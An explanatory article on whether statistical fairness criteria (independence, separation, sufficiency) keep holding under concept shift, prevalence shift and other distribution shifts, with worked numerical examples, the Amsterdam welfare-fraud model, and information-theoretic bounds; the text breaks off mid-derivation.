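# Do fairness criteria still hold when the test domain differs from the training domain? Evidence from concept-shift measures

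## Three fairness criteria and the ways a test domain can differ

In machine learning, a statistical fairness criterion requires some rate, such as the share of people a classifier accepts, to be equal across groups defined by a sensitive attribute such as sex, age or nationality. Developers check the criterion on the data they have, but the classifier is then used on other data, from another hospital, another state or a later year. If the two datasets follow different distributions, which is called distribution shift or dataset shift, a criterion that held on the first dataset may fail on the second.

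The city of Amsterdam built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It reweighted the training data until the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities. In a live pilot from June to August 2023, however, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of its original bias, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an account by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports of its own audit.

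### The criteria

Let X stand for the inputs, Y for the true label (1 or 0), A for the sensitive attribute and Ŷ for the model's decision. Most research on fairness under shift concerns three criteria, each a statement of statistical independence.

Independence requires Ŷ ⊥ A, meaning that a person's group A carries no information about the decision Ŷ. The acceptance rate P(Ŷ=1 | A) is therefore the same in every group. Many authors call this criterion demographic parity. It does not use the true label.

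Separation, usually called equalized odds in machine learning, requires the decision to be independent of group among people with the same true label (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y). Every group then has the same true positive rate (TPR), P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A), and the same false positive rate (FPR), P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A).

Sufficiency swaps the roles of Y and Ŷ and requires Y ⊥ A | Ŷ. Among cases that receive the same decision, the distribution of Y must be the same in every group. The positive predictive value (PPV), P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1, A), is the share of a group's positive decisions that are correct. Sufficiency requires this share to be equal across groups, and likewise the share of negative decisions that are correct. Predictive parity requires only equal PPV.

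For any of these rates, the fairness gap is the largest difference between groups. Amsterdam's original model, before the reweighting, shows how the gap can differ from one rate to another. A "positive" decision here is a flag for investigation, which is unwelcome. Lighthouse Reports published the flag rates, the false positive rates and the shares of flags that were wrong; the other figures can be calculated from these.

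| Rate | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Independence |
| Flagged, among those who merited investigation (TPR) | 44.4% | 59.2% | Separation |
| Flagged, among those who did not (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% | Separation |
| Merited investigation, among those flagged (PPV) | 60.4% | 66.7% | Sufficiency |
| Merited investigation, in the whole group (base rate) | 47.0% | 59.7% | none |

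The model violates all three criteria, but the violations don't all disadvantage the same group. It flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch applicants, whether or not they merited suspicion, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct. A flag counts as correct if it agrees with the caseworkers' label, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Separation and sufficiency both depend on these labels (Y), so unreliable labels make both criteria unreliable.

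The city chose to equalize the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags. That share is the FPR multiplied by one minus the base rate, and it matches none of the three criteria. The reversal in the pilot therefore shows that fairness by this measure did not transfer, but it does not by itself prove that independence, separation or sufficiency stopped holding.

When base rates differ between groups, a classifier generally cannot satisfy even two of the criteria at once. Write π for a group's base rate. The group's acceptance rate is

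π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different π, their acceptance rates differ unless TPR equals FPR, which would make the decision independent of the label. Independence and separation therefore conflict. PPV is π·TPR divided by the acceptance rate. When the groups share the same nonzero TPR and FPR, PPV rises with π, so separation and sufficiency also conflict. A group's base rate is the average of the share of positive labels among accepted people and the share among rejected people, weighted by the number of people in each set. If two groups had equal acceptance rates and equal predictive values, their base rates would be equal, so independence and sufficiency conflict when base rates differ.

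The conflict can be large in practice. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, forced a model's internal features to have the same distribution in every group. On Adult, a benchmark for predicting income, this cut the gap in acceptance rates from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized-odds gap grew from 0.28 to 0.40 and the gap in PPV from 0.18 to 0.49. They also cite a result that, under independence, the error rates of two groups must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, which is 12.7 percentage points for the Amsterdam figures above.

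### What can change between domains

A training domain is the distribution on which developers fit and check a model, and a test domain is one it meets later. Each is a joint distribution of X, Y and A, and two ways of factoring it are useful:

P(X,Y,A) = P(X,A) · P(Y | X,A)

P(X,Y,A) = P(A) · P(Y | A) · P(X | Y,A)

The factoring ending in P(Y | X,A) follows a classifier's order, from inputs to label. The one ending in P(X | Y,A) often suits medicine better, because diseases cause symptoms. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) accordingly treats a skin condition as a cause of what appears in the photograph. The common types of shift correspond to changes in particular factors.

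| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the distribution of the inputs | P(Y \| X,A) |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | P(X,A), if the shift is "pure"; otherwise nothing in particular |
| Group-wise prevalence shift | P(Y \| A) | P(X \| Y,A) |
| Change in group sizes | P(A) | P(X,Y \| A) |

Covariate shift occurs when, for example, a bank's applicants have lower incomes and larger debts during a recession, but an applicant with any given finances is as likely to repay as before.

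In concept shift, the relationship between the inputs and the label changes. In lending, this commonly happens when the economy or loan policy changes suddenly, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). In a medical example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), patients with the same symptoms may receive a different label after the diagnostic criteria for a mental illness are revised.

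Using a model can itself cause concept shift. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) describes a hypothetical model that lenders consult to predict who will become a homeowner. In this example, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners without a loan, and about 81% do with one. If lenders start approving more of these applicants, their probability of becoming homeowners rises even though their inputs have not changed.

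Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, illustrate group-wise prevalence shift with a hospital whose disease model dates from 2019. By 2023, environmental factors have made the disease much more common in one demographic group but not in another, while sick patients within each group look the same as before. In lending, the equivalent would be layoffs that raise defaults in one group, provided the new defaulters' records resemble those of earlier defaulters. Parikh and colleagues point out that developers also create such shifts when they deliberately over- or undersample one class. Amsterdam's data had at least a large difference in prevalence. More than half of the training records were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries.

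A change in group sizes, often called demographic shift, leaves the distribution of data within each group unchanged. A diagnostic model trained at a general hospital might be used at one with far more male patients, or a bank might open branches where most applicants are young.

The remaining factor, P(X | Y,A), changes when a clinic buys a new camera and the same rash looks different in its pictures. Schrouff and colleagues note that a new device can also become more available to some groups than to others, and to healthier or sicker people within each group. Several factors then change at once, which they call a compound shift. According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022), most shifts in real settings are compound.

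### The dispute over "concept shift"

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues with the first attempt, in 2012, to standardize the vocabulary for differences between training and test domains. They used "dataset shift" as the general term, with covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift as its types. Researchers still use these terms in different ways.

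*Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, defines concept shift as a change in P(Y | X) and places no condition on the inputs. Mishler and Dalmasso also require P(A,X) to stay fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) holds P(X) fixed in its table of shifts but notes that P(X) may change in other examples. Barrainkua and colleagues apply the term to a change in any conditional distribution, though they note that it originally referred to P(Y | X,A). Research on data streams uses a still broader definition. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) count any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels as concept drift, so covariate shift is a special case of it.

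Whether concept shift affects demographic parity depends on how concept shift is defined. Mishler and Dalmasso state that concept shift has no effect, which is correct under their definition because a fixed model given the same inputs makes the same decisions. Under a definition that allows the inputs to change, concept shift can affect demographic parity.

From here on, concept shift means a change in P(Y | X) between domains, whether or not anything else about the data changes. Concept shift is pure when the distribution of inputs and groups stays the same. X includes A if the model receives A as an input.

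Even with the meaning fixed, the categories overlap. A group-wise prevalence shift normally changes P(Y | X,A) too, by Bayes' rule. Suppose that in one group a certain cough affects 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. At a prevalence of 10%, the probability that a coughing member of the group has the disease is

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%.

At a prevalence of 30%, the probability that someone with the cough has the disease is 63%, twice what it was before, even though the disease causes the cough just as often. The share of the group with the cough has also risen, from 26% to 38%, so this is not a pure concept shift. The distribution of the inputs would have stayed the same only if they carried no information about the label.

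A change in group sizes can have a similar effect on a model that does not receive A. Suppose that among applicants with identical files, 90% repay in one group and 70% in the other. If the two groups are equally common among these applicants, 80% repay overall, but if the second group makes up four fifths of them, 74% do. P(Y | X) therefore changes with the group sizes even though P(Y | X,A) stays the same.

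Real events can be hard to classify for the same reason. Parikh and colleagues list updated diagnostic criteria as a possible cause of prevalence shift, while the textbook uses them to illustrate concept shift. Both labels may apply, but if the newly diagnosed patients have milder symptoms than the earlier ones, P(X | Y,A) has changed as well, and the change no longer meets the strict definition of a prevalence shift.

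The two domains can also contain different inputs. A lender that has never dealt with students has no training distribution of repayment for them, so their repayment in the test domain can't be compared with anything. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual average of the difference between domains can take arbitrary values in this situation. More data would not help, because the missing conditional probability is undefined, not just unknown.

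### Concept shift as a quantity

Several measures of concept shift come from information theory, which expresses uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a yes-or-no label is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the probability of a yes. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions, p and q, of the same variable. It is the average of log₂(p/q) over cases drawn from p, or roughly the price in bits of believing q when p is true. It is zero only when the distributions coincide, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

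Let T be the domain a case comes from. The conditional mutual information I(Y;T|X) measures how much knowing the domain reduces uncertainty about the label Y once the inputs X are known. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) split the total shift into two parts and define the size of one of them, concept shift, as I(Y;T|X).

Suppose half the patients with a particular set of symptoms come from each domain, and 25% of those in the training domain have the disease, compared with 75% in the test domain. The pooled rate is 50%, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Once the domain is known, the entropy falls to H(0.25) = H(0.75) ≈ 0.81 bits. The difference, about 0.19 bits, is the mutual information for these patients. The mutual information is always the average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the domains' rates from the pooled rate,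 and here both divergences are about 0.19 bits.

I(Y;T|X) depends on more than how far the label's probability has moved. It is an average over inputs, so if these patients make up half of all cases and nothing has changed for the rest, it falls from 0.19 bits to 0.09. It also depends on the mix of training and test cases. With nine training cases for every test case, the original 0.19 bits would become 0.07. A single total also doesn't show which group the change has affected.

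The three fairness criteria and the absence of concept shift can each be written as a mutual information equal to zero. Independence is I(Ŷ;A) = 0, separation is I(Ŷ;A|Y) = 0, sufficiency is I(Y;A|Ŷ) = 0, and the absence of concept shift is I(Y;T|X) = 0. This similarity makes it easy to confuse two questions. The first is whether a criterion that a classifier meets in the training domain still holds in the test domain. The second is whether enforcing a criterion during training reduces concept shift, so that the label depends on the model's features in much the same way in both domains. Answering yes to one question doesn't answer the other. A classifier can keep equal acceptance rates across groups in a new hospital while its diagnoses there get worse, and a model whose features keep a stable relation to the label can still accept the groups at diverging rates once their members' inputs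 change.

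## Which criteria survive which shift in a fixed classifier

Suppose a developer fits a classifier, checks it against a fairness criterion in the training domain, and then uses it in the test domain without refitting it or changing its thresholds. The decision rule is the same in both domains, so any new fairness gap must come from the data. Different criteria compare different rates, and each rate depends on only some factors of the joint distribution of X, Y and A, so a shift that does not change those factors cannot break the criterion.

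### Pure concept shift

A group's acceptance rate is the average decision over the group's inputs:

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = Σₓ Ŷ(x,a) · P(X=x | A=a).

This sum does not include the label Y, and a pure concept shift leaves P(X | A) unchanged, so the independence gap does not change. Mishler and Dalmasso prove this for shifts that a classifier causes by influencing decisions, such as who gets a loan, but the argument holds whatever causes the shift.

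A change in P(X | A) can break independence. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two groups, A=0 and A=1. A feature X averages 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. In the test domain, a measurement error adds γ to the average in group 1 only. The model predicts a number, β₀ + β₁X + β₂A, so independence requires at least that the groups have equal average predictions. The averages differ by |β₁ + β₂| in the training domain and by |β₁ + β₂ + β₁γ| in the test domain. Setting β₂ = −β₁ closes the gap in training but leaves a test gap of |β₁γ|, which can be arbitrarily large. Independence fails here even though P(Y | X,A), the distribution of the outcome given X and A, is the same in both domains.

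Retraining can also break independence, because the new rule depends partly on the new labels. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) analyzes a firm that accepts everyone whose score reaches their group's threshold and sets each threshold to maximize its own payoff. If the data understate one group's probability of being qualified, the firm raises only that group's threshold. It then accepts fewer members of that group, although nobody's inputs have changed.

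Separation and sufficiency do use the label. Mishler and Dalmasso write the error rates and predictive values in terms of P(Y=1 | X,A), and the exact change in each rate follows from those expressions. Let p be P(Y=1 | X,A=a) in the training domain and p + δ the same probability in the test domain, so that δ is the change at each input. The true positive rate of group a in the training domain is

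TPR_a = E[Ŷ·p | A=a] / π_a,

where π_a is the group's base rate. After the shift, the numerator is π_a·TPR_a + E[Ŷ·δ | A=a], and the new base rate is π'_a = π_a + E[δ | A=a]. Subtracting the old rate from the new one gives

TPR'_a − TPR_a = E[(Ŷ − TPR_a)·δ | A=a] / π'_a.

The false positive rate uses 1 − p in place of p, which reverses the sign of δ:

FPR'_a − FPR_a = −E[(Ŷ − FPR_a)·δ | A=a] / (1 − π'_a).

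PPV in group a is the average of p among accepted people, so it changes by the average of δ among them, E[δ | Ŷ=1, A=a]. Likewise, the share of positive labels among rejected people changes by E[δ | Ŷ=0, A=a].

The factor Ŷ − TPR_a is positive for accepted people and negative for rejected ones. More positive labels among accepted people therefore raise the true positive rate, while more positive labels among rejected people lower it. A classifier that met separation in training still meets it only if its true and false positive rates each change by the same amount in every group. Sufficiency still holds only if the average δ among accepted people is the same in every group, and likewise among rejected people.

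Some concept shifts leave one error rate unchanged. If a shift multiplies the probability of a positive label by the same factor β at every input, then δ = (β − 1)p, and the expectation in the formula for the true positive rate (TPR) is zero by the definition of that rate. Liao and Naghizadeh study this pattern as a labeling error, in which an earlier decision maker recognized qualified members of a disadvantaged group only with probability β. They prove that a rule fitted to have equal acceptance rates, or equal TPRs, on the biased labels keeps that property on the correct ones. Equal false positive rates (FPRs) do not carry over, so neither does separation. For example, in a group with a base rate of 0.5, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, overlooking one qualified person in five raises the FPR to 0.3 and leaves the TPR at 0.8. If some unqualified people are instead labeled as qualified at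 a constant rate, the TPR changes and the FPR stays the same.

The effect of label errors also depends on whose labels are wrong. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) reanalyzes data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on the assumption that the records miss some reoffending by white defendants. If the true rate among white defendants were 12 percentage points higher than the recorded one, it would equal the rate recorded for black defendants. That alone would not close the gaps between the groups in error rates and predictive value, which also depend on how many of the missed reoffenders the tool rated high-risk and how many it rated low-risk. The split that would close the gap differs by metric.

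Mishler and Dalmasso also show that when a model influences decisions, δ is the change in the probability of receiving some treatment, multiplied by the treatment's effect on the outcome and averaged over people with the same inputs. In their homeownership example, a loan raises a low-income applicant's chance of owning a home by about 51 percentage points, so approving loans for another 20% of such applicants would produce a δ of about 0.10. They recommend criteria based on the outcome each person would have had without the treatment. Changing who gets treated does not alter those outcomes, so separation and sufficiency defined on them survive this kind of shift. However, nobody can observe the untreated outcome of a person who received the treatment.

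### An example with one binary input

Suppose there are two groups, and half the members of each have X=1. The classifier accepts exactly those people, so Ŷ = X. In the training domain, 80% of people with X=1 and 20% of people with X=0 have a positive label. Each group has an acceptance rate of 0.5, a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and a PPV of 0.8, so the classifier satisfies all three criteria.

In Case 1, the label probabilities in group B alone move to 0.6 and 0.4. This would happen if someone flipped a third of group B's labels at random. The change δ is −0.2 for accepted people and +0.2 for rejected people, so the formula for the true positive rate gives

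[0.5 × (1 − 0.8) × (−0.2) + 0.5 × (0 − 0.8) × 0.2] / 0.5 = −0.2.

Group B's TPR falls to 0.6, its FPR rises to 0.4, and its PPV falls to 0.6. The two groups still have equal acceptance rates, but their error rates and predictive values now differ by 0.2.

In Case 2, both groups move to 0.6 and 0.4. Each now has a TPR of 0.6, an FPR of 0.4 and a PPV of 0.6, so no rate differs between the groups. The error rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but the classifier still satisfies every criterion.

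Case 2 depends on the groups having equal base rates as well as on the equal change. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) contains a theorem that equalized odds on noisy labels still gives equal true positive rates on clean ones if noise rates are the same in every group. If "noise rate" means the probability of recording a true label wrongly, the theorem also requires equal base rates. Suppose two groups have the same TPR of 0.8 and FPR of 0.2, but base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Flipping a third of the labels in both groups lowers the TPR to 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The second falls further because a smaller share of that group is truly positive, so wrong labels make up more of its positive labels.

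### Group-wise prevalence shift

Under a group-wise prevalence shift, it is separation that cannot fail. The true positive rate of group a can be written as

TPR_a = Σₓ Ŷ(x,a) · P(X=x | Y=1,A=a),

and the false positive rate is the same sum with Y=0. This kind of shift leaves P(X | Y,A) unchanged, so neither rate moves. Asiaee and Aryan prove the result for any classifier that applies a threshold, possibly a different one for each group, to a score. Equalized odds carries over exactly, as does the weaker requirement of equal true positive rates alone.

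The acceptance rate does depend on prevalence. The earlier formula for it, π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, can be rewritten as

P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) = FPR_a + π_a·Δ_a,

where Δ_a = TPR_a − FPR_a. A rise of one percentage point in prevalence therefore raises the acceptance rate by Δ_a points. The better a classifier separates positive from negative cases, the more its acceptance rate follows the prevalence.

Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a classifier cannot satisfy independence under two different sets of prevalences, except in special cases. With groups 0 and 1, equal acceptance before the shift means that FPR₀ + π₀Δ₀ = FPR₁ + π₁Δ₁. Equal acceptance afterwards requires the same equation with the new prevalences π'₀ and π'₁. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

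(π'₀ − π₀)·Δ₀ = (π'₁ − π₁)·Δ₁.

This holds if the classifier is uninformative in both groups (Δ = 0), or if only one group's prevalence changes and the classifier is uninformative in that group. Otherwise the two changes in prevalence must be in exactly the ratio Δ₁ to Δ₀, so if Δ is the same in both groups, both prevalences must move by the same number of percentage points.

A remark in the same paper gives a looser condition, that both prevalences change by the same factor, but this does not follow from the theorem. For example, a group with a prevalence of 0.2, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 has the same acceptance rate, 0.32, as a group with a prevalence of 0.3, a TPR of 0.74 and an FPR of 0.14. If both prevalences double, the acceptance rates become 0.44 and 0.50.

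Predictive value also depends on prevalence, and the dependence is simplest in odds:

PPV_a / (1 − PPV_a) = [π_a / (1 − π_a)] · [TPR_a / FPR_a].

The last factor stays fixed, so groups that had equal PPV before the shift have equal PPV afterwards only if the odds of a positive label, π/(1 − π), change by the same factor in every group. The same condition applies to the share of positive labels among rejected people, so it is the condition for sufficiency as a whole. With two groups, predictive parity and independence each survive only if the new pair of prevalences lies on a particular curve, which for independence is a straight line, so the two criteria are about equally unlikely to survive by coincidence. Asiaee and Aryan, who describe the condition for predictive parity only as a nonlinear constraint, conclude instead that predictive parity is even less robust than independence.

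In Case 3 of the example, a shift of this kind lowers group B's prevalence from 0.5 to 0.2 while its error rates stay fixed. Its acceptance rate becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, compared with 0.5 in the other group. Its PPV becomes 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, compared with 0.8 in the other group.

| | Acceptance rate | TPR | FPR | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups in training, and the unchanged group in Cases 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
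| Case 1: group B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Case 2: both groups | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Case 3: group B | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In these cases, a change in accuracy is a poor indicator of whether the fairness criteria still hold. Accuracy falls by 20 points in both groups in Case 2, where every criterion holds, and stays the same in Case 3, where independence and sufficiency both fail.

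Asiaee and Aryan tested their formulas on simulated data. They trained a model on data with prevalences of 0.3 and 0.5 in the two groups, then varied the test prevalences between 0.1 and 0.7. The equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03, while the gap in acceptance rates ranged from near zero to over 0.2, close to what the formula predicts. Because they generated the data so that P(X | Y,A) stayed fixed, the experiment tests the algebra but not how often P(X | Y,A) stays fixed in real prevalence shifts. In another simulation, they set new thresholds for each group, which in effect created a new classifier. This cut the acceptance gap in the test domain from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.03 to about 0.15.

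Medical evidence suggests that a test's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) often change with disease prevalence. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous trait. Diabetes, for instance, can be defined as a true fasting glucose of at least 7.0 mmol/L. A test measures the trait with some error, so it most often misclassifies people near the cutoff. If glucose levels fall across a population, diabetes becomes rarer and the remaining cases lie closer to the cutoff. The test then misses a larger share of them, so its TPR falls. Its FPR also falls. In the paper's simulation, the TPR and FPR each varied by about 30 percentage points over the range of prevalences.

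They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. About one in three showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and the test's error rates. In the pooled analysis, the share of healthy people who tested negative fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. If that range applied to the 30-point fall in Case 3, group B's FPR would drop from 0.20 to between 0.17 and 0.05, and separation would fail. Asiaee and Aryan's guarantee therefore depends on why the prevalence changed. It holds when a disease affects more people in the same form, and fails when the typical case becomes milder or more severe.

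### New inputs and new group sizes

Covariate shift within a group can break independence, as the measurement-error example showed, and usually changes the error rates too. Suppose the share of group B with X=1 in the one-input example falls from 0.5 to 0.2, while the label probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Group B's acceptance rate drops to 0.2, its TPR to 0.5 and its FPR to 0.06. Its PPV remains 0.8 because the classifier accepts only people with X=1.

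Sufficiency can also fail when accepted people have different inputs. Suppose half of a group's accepted members have a 95% chance of a positive label and the other half have a 65% chance, so the group's PPV is 0.8. If only people like the second half apply in the test domain, the PPV drops to 0.65.

A model that outputs a probability can avoid this problem. If its score equals P(Y=1 | X,A) at every input, then 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have a positive label, in every group and in both domains, however the mix of inputs changes. The score therefore satisfies sufficiency under any covariate shift. This requires the score to be right for each input, including inputs that were rare or absent in training, and not just on average within each group.

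A change in group sizes alone breaks none of the three criteria, because it leaves P(X,Y | A) unchanged and the criteria compare only rates computed within each group. This is true even when the change alters P(Y | X), as in the earlier example of loan applicants with identical files. In that case, a concept-shift measure that ignored group membership would detect a shift although no criterion was at risk.

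The overall acceptance rate does change with group sizes, unless the groups have equal rates. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, turn this fact into a definition of fairness. Let r₀ and r₁ be the acceptance rates of two groups and s the share of the population in group 1. The overall acceptance rate is

r₀ + s·(r₁ − r₀).

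As s goes from 0 to 1, the overall acceptance rate moves from r₀ to r₁, so the largest possible change is |r₁ − r₀|, which is the independence gap. A classifier satisfies independence if and only if its overall acceptance rate is the same for every mix of groups. In the paper's example, a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, so its overall rate can lie anywhere between 40% and 80%. A realistic change in the mix has a smaller effect. If the second group grows from 30% to 50% of the population, the overall rate falls by 8 points.

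Taturyan and colleagues prove the same for the true positive rate (TPR). The gap between groups equals the largest change in the overall TPR as the mix of groups among people with positive labels varies. They hold P(X | Y,A) and the overall share of positive labels fixed, but let the prevalence within groups, P(Y | A), change. Fixing that too could make the required mix impossible.

In practice, the mix of groups rarely changes alone. Taturyan and colleagues trained income classifiers on data from California and applied them to 11 other states. With standard methods for equalizing acceptance rates, the overall acceptance rate still fell as the share of White residents rose. Their own method kept the rate closer to a chosen target, though not perfectly constant, and they note that the states differ in more ways than the one kind of change their theory allows.

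### General conditions for transfer

Singh and colleagues give conditions that do not require anyone to name the type of shift. Let T be the domain, and let X stand for the features the classifier uses apart from A. The independence gap is the same in both domains if

X ⊥ T | A,

meaning that, within each group, the features have the same distribution in both domains. The separation gap is the same if

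X ⊥ T | Y,A,

meaning that this holds among people with the same group and label. Schrouff and colleagues restate both conditions. Pure concept shift satisfies the condition for independence, and group-wise prevalence shift satisfies the one for separation. By the same reasoning, the gaps in predictive value carry over if Y ⊥ T | Ŷ,A.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In Case 2, the share of people with X=1 among those with positive labels falls from 0.8 to 0.6 in both groups. This violates the condition for separation, but the separation gap stays at zero because the share changes equally in both groups.

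If the features X carry information about the label Y in every group, any shift other than a change in group sizes removes the guarantee of independence, separation, or both. Within a group, the distribution of X is a mixture of its distributions among positive and negative cases, weighted by prevalence. The conditions for independence and separation together require that neither the mixture nor its two components change. Prevalence could then change only if the two components were identical, which would make X useless for predicting Y.

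Developers can sometimes meet a condition by leaving out a feature. Singh and colleagues describe a flu model that uses a patient's exposure risk, age group and body temperature, with age group as the sensitive attribute. Clinicians take the temperature at some sites and patients report their own at others, so temperature depends on the site even among patients of the same age group and flu status. A model that uses only exposure risk and age group meets the condition for separation. In the researchers' simulation, a model of this kind trained with an equalized-odds constraint stayed accurate and close to fair under large shifts. Under small shifts, it was less accurate than it would have been with temperature.

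Developers can test the condition for independence with unlabeled cases from the test domain if they know each person's group. The condition for separation involves the label Y, so without test labels they have to rely on knowledge of how the domains differ. A compound shift may violate every condition, as Schrouff and colleagues found when they moved a dermatology model to a new country.

The table below assumes a classifier that met the criterion exactly in the training domain and has not changed since. "Preserved" means that the criterion holds for every such classifier.

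| Shift | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure concept shift | Preserved | Holds only if TPR changes equally in every group, and FPR does too | Holds only if the average δ is equal across groups among accepted people, and also among rejected people |
| Group-wise prevalence shift | Holds only if the change in prevalence times (TPR − FPR) is equal across groups | Preserved | Holds only if the odds of a positive label change by the same factor in every group |
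| Covariate shift within groups | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail for decisions; preserved for a score equal to P(Y=1 \| X,A) |
| Change in group sizes only | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Compound shift | No general guarantee | No general guarantee | No general guarantee |

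## Concept shift measured in bits, and what enforcing a criterion does to it

A developer can impose a fairness criterion during training, instead of checking a finished classifier against it, hoping that the model will then predict better in the test domain. Federici and colleagues worked out when this works. They express both the criteria and the shift in bits, which lets them bound one by the other.

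### Splitting the total shift

Federici and colleagues pool the cases from both domains and use T to record whether each case was selected into the training data (T=1) or not (T=0). The selection can depend on the inputs, the label, chance, and other factors such as location or group. In their example, a model predicts cholesterol from blood pressure and is trained on data from people who complained of chest pain. At any given blood pressure, these people have higher cholesterol than others, so the model overestimates cholesterol for everyone else.

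The mutual information I(X,Y;T) measures how much a case's inputs and label together reveal about its domain. It is zero only if the two domains have the same distribution. The chain rule of information theory splits it into two parts:

I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X).

The covariate shift, I(X;T), is the information the inputs alone provide about the domain, and I(Y;T|X) is the concept shift. The identity I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X) holds for any data, but it counts the inputs first and the label second, so a shift in prevalence contributes to both terms.

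A larger concept shift does not mean a larger fairness problem. The table gives the split for the three cases of the one-input example, assuming equal numbers of training and test data points, two groups of equal size, and a model that receives A as an input.

| | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Criteria that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: label probabilities change in group B | 0 | 0.017 bits | Separation, sufficiency |
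| Case 2: they change equally in both groups | 0 | 0.035 bits | None |
| Case 3: prevalence falls in group B | 0.012 bits | 0.024 bits | Independence, sufficiency |

Concept shift is largest in Case 2, where every criterion still holds. It is half as large in Case 1, because only half the population is affected, yet the two groups' error rates move apart by 0.2. If the calculation left out group membership, the figure for Case 1 would drop to 0.010 bits, because the other group's unchanged labels would partly hide the change in group B.

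### A lower limit on the combined error

Concept shift has a more direct connection with accuracy. Let q(Y|X) be the probabilities that a model predicts. Federici and colleagues define its error in a domain as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the true probabilities there, averaged over that domain's inputs. A model that outputs the true probabilities has zero error by this definition, even if the labels themselves are noisy. They prove that for every model

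training error + test error ≥ I(Y;T|X) / (1 − α),

where α is the smaller of P(T=0) and P(T=1), the shares of the two domains in the pooled data.

The proof is short. A model that does not know the domain must give the same prediction for the same input in both. The best single prediction for the pooled data is the pooled rate of positive labels, and its average error is exactly I(Y;T|X). Every other prediction does at least as badly, so

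P(T=1) · training error + P(T=0) · test error ≥ I(Y;T|X).

Both weights are at most 1 − α, so replacing them with 1 − α cannot make the left side smaller. Dividing by 1 − α then gives the bound.

In the earlier example, 25% of patients with identical symptoms have the disease in the training domain and 75% do in the test domain. With equally many cases from each domain, the concept shift is 0.19 bits and α is 0.5, so the training and test errors must add up to at least 0.38 bits. A prediction of 50% reaches this minimum, with an error of 0.19 bits in each domain, but nothing in the training data favors 50%. A flexible model fitted to those data predicts 25%, which gives it no training error and a test error of 0.79 bits. Because such a model has no training error, its test error alone must be at least as large as the minimum for the sum, so it must err in the test domain whenever there is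 concept shift.

The bound becomes weak when one domain dominates. With nine training cases for every test case, the concept shift is 0.07 bits and the lower limit falls to 0.08, although the fitted model's test error is still 0.79 bits. The weighted inequality in the proof gives a tighter limit here. With zero training error, the test error must be at least 0.07/0.1, or 0.70 bits.

### Latent concept shift

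This limit holds for every model, including one that ignores part of X. Ignoring the part whose relation to the label changes can still reduce the test error, usually at the cost of a higher training error. Many models first turn the inputs into a representation Z, a set of learned features, and then predict the label from Z. The part that computes Z is the encoder. If it is deterministic, the test error splits exactly into two parts:

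test error = I(X;Y|Z) + latent test error, both measured in the test domain.

The first part is the information about Y that X contains but Z does not. The latent test error is the divergence between the true distribution of Y given Z in the test domain and the model's prediction from Z. If the encoder adds random noise, the sum of the two is an upper bound on the test error.

Latent concept shift, I(Y;T|Z), controls the second part. For a value z that occurs in both domains, Federici and colleagues give the bound
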